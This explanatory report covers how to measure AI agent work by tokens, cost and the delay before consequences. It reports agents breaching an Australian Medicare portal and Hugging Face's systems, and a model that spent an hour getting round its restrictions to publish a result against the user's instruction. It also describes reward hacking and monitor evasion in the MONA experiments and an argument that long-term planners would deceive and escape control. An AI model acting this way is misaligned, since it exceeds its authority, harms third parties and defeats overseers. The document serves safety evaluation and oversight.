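When an agent fails at its token limit, the tester can't tell whether the task was too hard or the budget too small. Any measure based on success rates, including the time horizon, therefore depends on the budget. METR (2026) acknowledges that its time-horizon method doesn't fully specify how many tokens or other resources an agent may use. This matters a lot if agents are still improving with more resources when they cost as much as a person, but little if they stop improving long before then.

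McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave models much larger budgets than usual. The table shows how much the average score rose on the five benchmarks in their main experiment.

| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
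| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (work in a terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |

Some of these gains come from extra guesses. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, and a task counted as solved if any of them was right. In half the runs, the agent also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Someone who doesn't already have the answers should expect smaller gains from a bigger budget. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is between one and two of them.

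METR tries to make its budgets large enough that they don't limit the result. It runs each agent up to a token and time limit, then checks whether the token budget was enough to reach a plateau, where more tokens no longer raise the success rate. A plateau can be hard to recognize. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord points out that some models in METR's chart seemed to level off and then improved just before the limit, because they held back their answers until the last moment. METR had published the chart partly to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 too soon.

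McFadyen and colleagues use a simple numerical check. They compare the success rate y at the full budget with the rate at half the budget:

growth = (y(full) − y(half)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of percentage points the agent would gain from ten times the budget if it kept improving at that rate. If an agent solves 58% of tasks within 5 million tokens and 60% within 10 million, the result is 2 / 0.301, or 6.6 points. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything under 1 point as a plateau. In 500 runs, an agent under that threshold has at most one new success in the second half of the budget. All six models they tested on TerminalBench were above the threshold at 10 million tokens, so their scores at that budget are probably too low.

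This check needs only one set of runs if the tester records when each success happened. But an agent that knows it has 5 million tokens may work differently from one that is halfway through 10 million, so results at half the budget are only an estimate of what a smaller budget would produce.

Testers sometimes keep the token budget small on purpose. A METR note on capability measures (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that it set a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, agents succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. A horizon measured under that cap is useful for comparing agents, but it understates what they can do with more tokens.

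### A 32-step simulated attack

AISI also tests agents on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI found that, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts, but later AISI results showed 3 of 10. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10.

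With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six could be due to chance. But the newer version also finished a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, which is better evidence that it had improved.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at how five models' progress on the 32 steps depended on tokens. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 Codex were still improving at 100 million tokens, so their results are a minimum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview probably because it had already completed most of the steps. According to The Decoder, AISI had said earlier that even the best models hadn't levelled off. The two findings can both be right, since Mythos Preview came later.

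METR's 50% horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview and the slope calculated earlier imply that the model should complete about 45% of 20-hour tasks. Three and six successes in ten attempts are both consistent with that, but one task with an estimated human time is a weak test.

### What an hour of agent work costs

Prices differ between models, so token counts are a poor guide to cost. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents use a computer, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the highest score and took about as long as GPT-6 Astra, but cost $0.11 per task compared with Astra's $0.71.

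Toby Ord asked in December 2025 whether agents were becoming more expensive as their time horizons grew. He defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of attempting a task at the agent's 50% horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The hours are human time, so an agent that spends $20 on a task that takes people two hours costs $10 an hour, even if it finishes in ten minutes.

Ord couldn't use METR's total spending to answer his question, because METR often keeps agents running long after they have stopped improving. He instead took rough figures from METR's chart of time horizon against cost. For each agent, he looked for the "sweet spot", the task length at which its hourly cost is lowest, and the saturation point, where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

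At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and $40 an hour (o3), while human software engineers cost about $120 an hour. The agents were much more expensive near their limits, where Grok 4 cost $13 an hour and o3 cost $350 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

These are costs per attempt, and half the attempts at an agent's 50% horizon fail. METR's note on capability measures describes "cost of pass", which accounts for this by dividing the cost of one attempt by its chance of success. For a two-hour task, one GPT-5 attempt would cost $240, the same as a person, but each success would cost $480. That figure is too low for the third or so of tasks near GPT-5's horizon that it failed every time.

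Ord considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, METR's trend partly reflects higher spending, and practical use will fall further behind the trend. He cautions that his analysis covers only a few models and that METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

In February 2026, Epoch AI replied, mainly to a related essay by Ord, that all the models in his cost analysis were among the best available when they came out, so the analysis doesn't show how quickly the same ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, GPT-5's $120 an hour on two-hour tasks would fall to $13 within about 12 to 17 months.

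The two arguments are compatible. An employer who can wait a year will probably pay much less for the same work, while one who always wants the longest possible tasks done may keep paying high prices. Epoch AI acknowledges that its estimate of how fast prices fall may be too high for real work, because it relies on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do unusually well. It adds that prices may fall more slowly in future.

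### The expenditure horizon

Token counts also leave out the cost of experiments. In *Athanor*, running the agents' models accounted for only 9% of the total cost, and the other $10,800 went to graphics processors (GPUs) for training.

METR proposed a measure in July 2026 that includes both. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a person make equal progress on the same problem. Below that budget the agent gives better value, and above it the person does. METR's note defines it as the largest x for which

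s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that the agent and the person reach after spending x dollars. The measure assumes that agents make fast progress at first and then slow down more than people do.

METR estimated the human labor behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. METR settled on about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

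Six models then worked on a version from March 2026, with up to about $10,000 per run for tokens and experiments. METR remeasured the speed of their solutions because chance variation can look like progress. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to have made no progress, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300.

Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300. For that money, Opus 4.8 and a person would each gain about 1.3%, since human work costs $2,500 per 1% gained. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would gain about 4%.

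The result depends heavily on the estimate for people:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption by a factor of ten changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since it couldn't easily count background reading or earlier research, and this would make the true horizons longer. The $14,400 figure is more than METR planned to spend on a run, so it seems to be based on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more.

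Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes this high share to its setup, which gave each agent constant access to 32 GPUs. It doubts that a cheaper setup would change the horizons much, because the agents' progress had nearly levelled off. More computing also doesn't guarantee a better result. *RSI Arena* (2026) had ten agents train language models and found a correlation of −0.21 between the GPU time they used and how highly people rated the results, which isn't a clear relationship with so few agents.

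### Blind spots in the expenditure horizon

The expenditure horizon only works for problems with a numerical score and fairly steady progress. Even then, a better score may not be useful. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes were tricks that worked only for the exact target, such as stopping training as soon as the model reached it.

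METR also tested agents working alone, but researchers usually work with agents. A person and an agent together might do better than either alone, although METR found earlier that AI help can make people slower. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the test left out several newer models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the figures may already understate what agents can do.

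The expenditure horizon is no longer well defined once agents are better value than humans at every budget, because the human and agent curves never cross. *TasteVal* (October 2026), a test of judgment in experimental research, found this on four tasks, where Claude Opus 5.5 did better than human experts at lower cost.

METR's note suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score instead. If a person needs $2,000 to reach it and an agent needs $250, the agent costs one-eighth as much. This ratio can still be calculated when the agent is always ahead, but it may be different for a higher score.

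## Tracing the delay before consequences

A run can finish in ten minutes and still cause trouble months later. To measure this delay, a tester lists the agent's external changes and records when the agent made each one, when its effect appears, when someone responsible notices, and when it becomes irreversible. The consequence delay is the time from the change to its effect, and the detection lag is the time from the change to when someone notices. People can prevent the harm only if they notice while there is still enough time to undo the change.

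Suppose an agent spends ten minutes on office work for an online shop and makes three mistakes:

| Mistake | Effect appears | Owner notices | Owner can undo it until | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails every customer a wrong refund offer | Within minutes | The same afternoon | The moment of sending | No |
| Cancels the renewal of the shop's web address | Day 60, when the site goes down | Day 60 | Day 90, when somebody else can register the address | Yes |
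| Turns off backups | Day 120, when a disk fails | Day 120 | Just before the disk fails | No |

The email had the shortest delay, but nobody could have taken it back even a minute later. The cancelled renewal went unnoticed for two months, and the owner still had 30 days to fix it.

In the second and third rows, the owner notices the effect rather than the change, so the detection lag is as long as the consequence delay. If the owner had read a list of the agent's external changes the next morning, only the email would have been too late to fix. Such a list can be much shorter than the log. It would have two entries for the 98-action run in the simulated company.

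The deadline is often less definite than in this example. An owner can correct a wrong price in a database at any time, but every invoice that has used the price needs correcting too. A tester could estimate how much work it would take to undo the change after a day, a week and a month.

### Time to respond

People have to respond to a problem, as well as notice it, before the deadline. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers an agent that writes code inside a company. If the company waits to shut the agent down until someone confirms that it is scheming, harmful code may already be in a product. The paper proposes holding back everything the agent writes until it passes a review. A slow review then delays the code but doesn't give the harm more time to happen.

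People will still discover some problems later, for example by studying the agent's whole history of contributions. The company would then trace everything the agent had contributed since it last had a clean record, remove it from every version of the software, and check it again. This works for code the company controls, but it wouldn't work for the refund email.

Restoring the agent itself to an earlier state often isn't enough either. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Most of these runs involved answering questions, so restoring the agent might be enough less often when agents send messages or move money.

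They also looked at how long mistakes go unnoticed within a run. The median mistake occurred 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the mistake and its symptom was 67% of the run. The gap is long partly because they date the symptom to the final answer or the end of the run. A more useful finding is that 72% of the runs contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An AI model annotated the runs, so these percentages are rough.

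### 83 days in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

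| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |

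The usual figure for the delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That count runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. With both dates in the same country's time, the delay was 83 days. A one-day difference doesn't matter here, but it would for an incident that lasted hours, so a record should state its time zone.

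The length of each stage is more informative than the total delay. For up to 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach. For at least 29 more, it knew but hadn't told Services Australia. The agency took about a day and a half to see the email, because staff checked that inbox once a day, and another four days to confirm the problem and close the portal. Better monitoring at OpenAI could have shortened the first stage, but in the second OpenAI chose to wait. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to tell people early, even with partial information.

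Earlier notice would have helped with only some of the consequences. Once the agent had read the files, nobody could undo that, even a minute later. The agent had also left a small test file on the server, which the agency could delete whenever it found out. But the weakness that let the agent in stayed open for 88 days, and somebody else could have used it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Services Australia rated the incident as low impact.

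### Nine days at Hugging Face

A much larger intrusion came to light much sooner. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and connected the intrusion to its agents on 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began. It made this public the next day.

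Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help, whereas Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The detection lag therefore depends partly on whose system the agent enters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, the Medicare lag could have been much longer.

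The nine-day figure also depends on who counts as "someone responsible". In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site. Fortune (2026) reports that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks, but OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story. A record should therefore give separate dates for when the developer, the affected organisation and the public found out.

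OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during training. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, Kwon says this let the company alert the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, described by the company itself.

Known detection lags are also biased because they come only from incidents that somebody found. An undiscovered breach from January has no recorded lag. As with the person who gave up on a METR task after 180 minutes, we know only that the true figure is longer than the time observed. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and is still searching about 50 petabytes of records in a review that goes back to November 2025. The average known lag may rise as the search finds older cases, even if OpenAI now catches new ones within days.

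### Finding harm after a run

Testers have measured how much harm an AI judge finds, but not how long the harm takes to appear. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared judges that read the log of a run with judges that inspected the environment the agent had changed. In two test environments, the log judge found 53% of confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94%. In a third, the log judge found 67%, and the two together found 77%.

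Someone who wants to fill in the "notices" column should therefore check the accounts, files and databases directly. But this check covers only the state of the environment at the end of the run. The shop's backups would already be off by then, so a good judge might flag them. A harm that depends on what people do next month would be much harder to spot.

Late effects can also be difficult to trace to the agent. *AgentLoupe* (2026) points out that files an agent leaves behind may trigger activity in an unrelated program after the agent has exited. An investigator who sees only that activity may have no reason to connect it to the run.

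There seem to be no good figures for how consequence delays are distributed in ordinary use. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible concerns only the deadline for undoing them, not when their effects appeared or when anyone noticed.

### Four delays that people confuse

Researchers also use "horizon" for delays that have little to do with when people notice harm. Suppose an agent orders stock for a toy shop in September. The supplier's website confirms the order in two seconds, which is the delay before the agent gets feedback during the task. The agent may have trained in simulated shops where it was scored after each week of sales, so feedback in training took a week. It ordered for Christmas, so it planned three months ahead. The owner discovers in January that it ordered far too many dolls, which is a detection lag of about four months.

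Changing one of these delays doesn't necessarily change the others. A slower website wouldn't make the agent plan further ahead, and an owner who checked orders every evening would shorten the detection lag without affecting how the agent was trained.

### How long training has to wait for feedback

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra named the delay in training feedback the "effective horizon length", while estimating how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. AI Futures Project, which quotes her definition in *Beyond the last horizon*, knows of no earlier discussion of AI horizons. She defined the effective horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, before one can tell with a given level of confidence whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. She measured it in subjective seconds, which are roughly seconds of experience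 for a model running at human speed.

For a model learning to write grammatical English, the effective horizon is probably about one word, because the next word quickly shows whether a prediction was good. For a model learning to run a company, it could be years. In Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, the computation needed for training is:

computation = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model uses per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length, and P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model. K and α are constants estimated from earlier research. Because H multiplies everything else, a model with a one-hour horizon needs 3,600 times as much computation as an otherwise identical model with a one-second horizon. Cotra thought a horizon anywhere from one second to several years was plausible for a transformative model, and called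 the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A match of the team battle game Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system played well after training with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra attributes this to its fast combat, which was so good that the system could win with mediocre overall strategy.

She also gives an artificial example of a simulated body that has to learn to walk. Moving at all is difficult to learn, but each step gives feedback at once. Choosing the right direction is simple to learn, but the feedback takes 10,000 steps. If we suppose that the first skill makes up 999 parts of the problem and the second makes up one part, the effective horizon is:

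(999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) / 1,000 = 11 steps

Few people would guess a horizon length of 11 when the reward arrives after 10,000 steps. Cotra doubts how well this example represents real training, because it is hard to say what share of a model is devoted to each skill. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* questions the role of H more generally. It accepts that the data needed probably grows in proportion to a model's size, but disputes the extra factor for a long horizon.

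Effective horizon length is a property of a training problem, so it doesn't measure an agent's time horizon or show whether the agent's actions will have delayed effects. For example, a model trained with feedback on each word can write an email that causes trouble for years.

### Training that doesn't look ahead

Cotra noted that human approval can replace long waits in training. Adults praise small children for brushing their teeth, so the children learn the habit without waiting years for its benefits. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a safety method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA).

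The method is meant to prevent a particular kind of reward hacking, where an agent gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action sets up the cheating and a later one collects the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards, encourages such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow:

value of an action = *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

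Here *r*₀ is the immediate reward, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the expected rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. MONA sets γ to 0 and adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

value of an action = *r*₀ + approval

In one of the experiments, an agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a block go in. The agent gets 1 point per block and loses 0.01 per move. If it pushes a block in front of the camera first, it can score with both. If the honest solution takes 5 moves and the cheating one takes 12, the honest one earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 points and the cheating one earns 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, so ordinary training rewards blocking the camera. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and gets no credit for the second block, so the agent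 learns it only if the overseer approves of it.

The other two experiments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so bad programs passed. With MONA, it scored lower in training, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

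In the last experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality rarely flagged these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinarily trained model's decisions got much worse. The MONA model's decisions hardly changed, and they were about as good as possible without knowing the nationality.

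### What MONA costs

MONA agents usually earn less reward than ordinary ones because they can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that beat a champion in 2016 partly through a move that top players first thought was a mistake. An overseer would probably have disapproved of that move.

In the camera experiment, the researchers also varied how many steps of future reward the agent considered. Longer horizons made cheating more likely. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very inaccurate approval, they found a horizon at which the agent did well without cheating, so developers may not be limited to a horizon of either one step or the whole task.

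In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the approval by letting the overseer see what an action leads to. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval. The hints about nationality came back because they again earned a reward. The overseer therefore has to base approval on whether an action looks sensible, much as people do in METR's judgment tasks, and may be wrong.

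MONA doesn't help with cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering the user, and it leaves the agent with a reason to mislead the overseer. The evidence for longer tasks is limited, since the language models took only two steps and the longer runs were on a toy grid.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on early 2025 systems because the risks from them were limited. That advice is worth reconsidering after the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI attributes mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tasks. OpenAI also found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar behaviour. Nobody has tested whether MONA would have prevented this, and it probably wouldn't have if a single step of cheating was enough to earn the reward.

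### Agents that plan far ahead

MONA limits which future rewards training takes into account, but a trained agent may still plan for the distant future. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues are most worried about such planning in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024). They roughly define a long-term planning agent as one that chooses plans by how well it expects them to serve a goal over a long period.

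They argue that such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might otherwise stop it from reaching its goal. Testing is unlikely to reveal this if the agent is capable enough. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until it has more freedom, and a test that gave it a real chance to escape would be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. The abstract also mentions mandatory reporting.

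The argument about testing is strong for an agent that plans this way. Finding misbehaviour in today's agents doesn't refute the argument, because those agents may not be good enough at hiding their misbehaviour.

The proposal is harder to apply, since a regulator would need to decide how far ahead an agent may plan and how to measure that. An agent that orders Christmas stock in September plans three months ahead and is presumably harmless. An agent's written reasoning isn't a reliable guide either, since models playing a board game mostly ignored the later moves they had written down. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out on their own. A regulator can observe those actions, but they reveal less about what the agent will do once it has more freedom.

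A ban on long-term planning could also miss agents with short-term goals. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to pass an evaluation that was already under way. Their behaviour supports the claim that agents may get around controls to reach a goal, but it suggests that the goal doesn't have to be distant.

### Is this the length that matters for safety?

Consequence delay is arguably the most important measure for safety, because a brief action can have a late and lasting effect that no other measure captures. The Medicare breach happened early one morning, and measuring the run's actions, runtime and tokens would not capture anything about the 88 days that followed.

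A longer delay doesn't make harm worse. The Medicare breach took far longer to come to light than the Hugging Face intrusion, but the breach's known effects were much smaller than those of the intrusion, in which agents gained control of several groups of servers. *LLM Harms* (2025) contrasts invented medical advice, which can do harm within seconds, with growing wage inequality, which takes years. Fast harm may be more dangerous because nobody has time to step in.

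A late effect is also weak evidence about what the agent intended. The agent that cancelled the shop's web address may have been trying to save money that day and never considered what would happen in two months. Another agent could have a plan spanning years whose first step does obvious damage immediately. Anyone worried about Cohen and colleagues' kind of agent has to study how it chooses its actions, because the dates of its effects can't establish how far ahead it plans.

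Some harms don't have a single action from which to measure the delay. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) describes people who came to rely on a chatbot over weeks, sometimes withdrawing from friends and losing sleep, often without any one reply that was plainly to blame. Single-session tests give little warning of such harms. A tester would have to follow the same users for weeks and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot.

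The most practical objection is that nobody can know the consequence delay before the run. The shop's owner can't predict when a disk will fail. The deadline for undoing a change is often easier to find out, since banks can tell the owner how long they can recall a payment, and registrars how long they hold an expired web address. If a bank can recall a payment for 24 hours and staff review the agent's payments once a week, most mistakes will be permanent by the time anyone sees them. The owner can work that out before the agent makes its first payment, and either review payments daily or require approval for each one.

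## Choosing a measure for a safety question

The shop's owner started with a harm, a payment that nobody could recall, and then worked out which times to compare. The same order works for other safety questions. The evaluator describes the harm, writes down what would have to be true of the agent or the task for it to happen, and picks the measure closest to that condition. The evaluator then checks the answer against a second measure, preferably one that goes wrong for different reasons.

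Suppose a hospital worries that an agent managing its appointments will cancel operations by mistake. Patients will lose their operations only if the agent can cancel without approval and staff find out too late to restore the booking. The agent's time horizon hardly matters, because a cancellation takes one action. The hospital should count how many cancellations the agent can make between checks, then compare how long staff take to notice a cancellation with how long the slot stays free.

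### Five tasks on six measures

The choice of measure matters because the six measures rank tasks so differently. The table compares five tasks, mostly adapted from earlier examples, using invented but plausible figures:

- An agent solves a hundred unrelated maths problems, one after another. Each would take a person an hour, and takes the agent 15 minutes and five actions.
- An agent checks a ten-hour training run 60 times and reports at the end.
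- An agent that knows the method solves the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, sending each move as a separate tool call.
- An agent repairs a program with 40 faults, each of which hides the next. A person would need 12 minutes per fault, and the agent needs three minutes and three actions.
- An agent cancels the renewal of a shop's web address, and the site goes down 60 days later.

The numbers in brackets are ranks, where 1 is the longest, and bold marks the longest task on each measure. Token counts include only new text.

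| Task | Human time | Actions | Depth | Runtime | Tokens | Consequence delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundred maths problems | 1 hour (2) | 500 (2) | 5 (2) | **25 hours (1)** | **2 million (1)** | Minutes (2) |
| Training-run watch | 10 minutes (4) | 60 (4) | 2 (3) | 10 hours (2) | 60,000 (4) | Minutes (2) |
| Tower of Hanoi | 34 minutes (3) | **1,023 (1)** | 1 (4) | 51 minutes (4) | 100,000 (3) | Minutes (2) |
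| Forty faults | **8 hours (1)** | 120 (3) | **40 (1)** | 2 hours (3) | 200,000 (2) | Minutes (2) |
| Cancelled renewal | 1 minute (5) | 1 (5) | 1 (4) | 10 seconds (5) | 2,000 (5) | **60 days (1)** |

The Tower of Hanoi takes the most actions but ties for the least depth, because an agent that knows the method could send every move in one turn. The training-run watch is second by runtime but fourth by human time. The cancelled renewal comes last, or ties for last, on every measure except consequence delay. A company that reviewed only its agents' "long" tasks would miss the renewal unless it measured length by consequence delay.

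Some ranks also depend on how many agents share the work and how human time is counted. With a hundred agents working in parallel, the maths problems would take 15 minutes and fall from first to fourth by runtime. They rank second by human time only because METR counts them as a one-hour task done many times. Adding up all hundred hours would put them first.

### Can an agent complete a harmful project unaided?

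For this to happen, the agent has to replace all the skilled work the project requires. Human time is the natural first measure, provided the agent's time horizon was measured on the same kind of work. METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research partly because the dangers it worries about most depend on those abilities, as Rein explained on AXRP. A horizon measured in those fields is much less informative about a project that also requires handling laboratory equipment.

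Depth is a good second measure because it affects whether the agent has to manage the whole project at once. Suppose a project would take a person 40 hours, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and the slope of 0.59 calculated for Mythos Preview. If the work is one long chain, the agent succeeds about 20% of the time. If the same 40 hours of work consists of ten separate four-hour parts, the agent completes each part 64% of the time. With up to three independent tries at each part, and a reliable way to tell which tries worked, it finishes all ten about 63% of the time.

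A test of agents working alone will understate the danger if a person can help, because someone who can do the two hardest steps of a task needs an agent only for the rest.

Some evidence supports using human time here. In AISI's simulated network attack, the first agents to finish were also among those with the longest time horizons. But this is only one simulated project, and the claim that real attacks of a given length become likely once agents reach that time horizon still rests mainly on argument.

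### How much can happen between human checks?

An agent can do more damage before anyone steps in if it takes more actions between checks. An agent that takes six actions a minute takes 360 actions between hourly checks and 2,880 between checks eight hours apart. If each action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action between checks would rise from 3.5% to 25%.

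The number of external changes an agent makes is usually a better measure than its total number of actions, because most actions only read something or change the agent's own files. Two unsupervised payments may matter more than 2,000 file edits. Runtime is a useful second measure because it can be compared with the hours people are away, which don't depend on the agent's speed. If a run starts at 6 p.m. and nobody returns until 9 a.m., 15 hours will pass before anyone can read the log.

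OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the company's use of an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model did things that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It once spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions so that it could publish a research result. The benchmark's instructions were to post the result publicly, but the user had told the model to share it only inside the company.

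A half-hour limit on the run would probably have prevented that failure. But the case doesn't show that long runs are more dangerous per action, because the new model may also have been better at finding weaknesses. It better supports OpenAI's point that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted.

Checking every action isn't enough either, unless the check considers the whole sequence. OpenAI describes another case in which the model took steps that could each look acceptable but together worked towards something nobody would have approved. An automatic check examined the actions as they happened, so a count of actions between checks would have been close to zero.

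OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews runs in progress and can pause them. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped them behave well for longer. This suggests that the rate of harmful actions can rise during a run. If it does, the calculation above would underestimate the risk of a long run.

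When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI gives no counts, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked the result. The post came out on the day OpenAI connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents, but doesn't discuss the intrusion. The post supports watching whole runs, but it is weak evidence of how well this particular monitor works.

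### Can people stop the harm in time?

Here, the measure is a comparison between two times. People can undo a change if

detection lag + response time < time until the change is permanent

The average detection lag can make a review schedule look safer than it is. Suppose staff review an agent's changes every morning at nine and need four hours to reverse one, and a change becomes permanent after 24 hours. If the agent makes changes at random times of day, the average detection lag is 12 hours, so on average staff finish reversing a change after 16 hours, eight hours before it would become permanent. But they are too late to reverse changes made in the first four hours after a review, about one in six. Reviewing every 12 hours would solve the problem, since even the slowest response would then take 16 hours.

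The consequence delay matters mainly when people rely on noticing the effect, as with the shop's backups. The second measure should be the number of external changes, since a daily review is realistic for ten changes but probably not for ten thousand.

The evidence linking slow detection to harm is quite direct, although it comes from a handful of incidents, such as the Medicare breach. When harm is immediately permanent, faster detection only prevents it from happening again, so preventing the first case requires approval beforehand.

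### How many attempts can someone afford?

A person who wants to misuse an agent may need only one success. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At 30% per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%.

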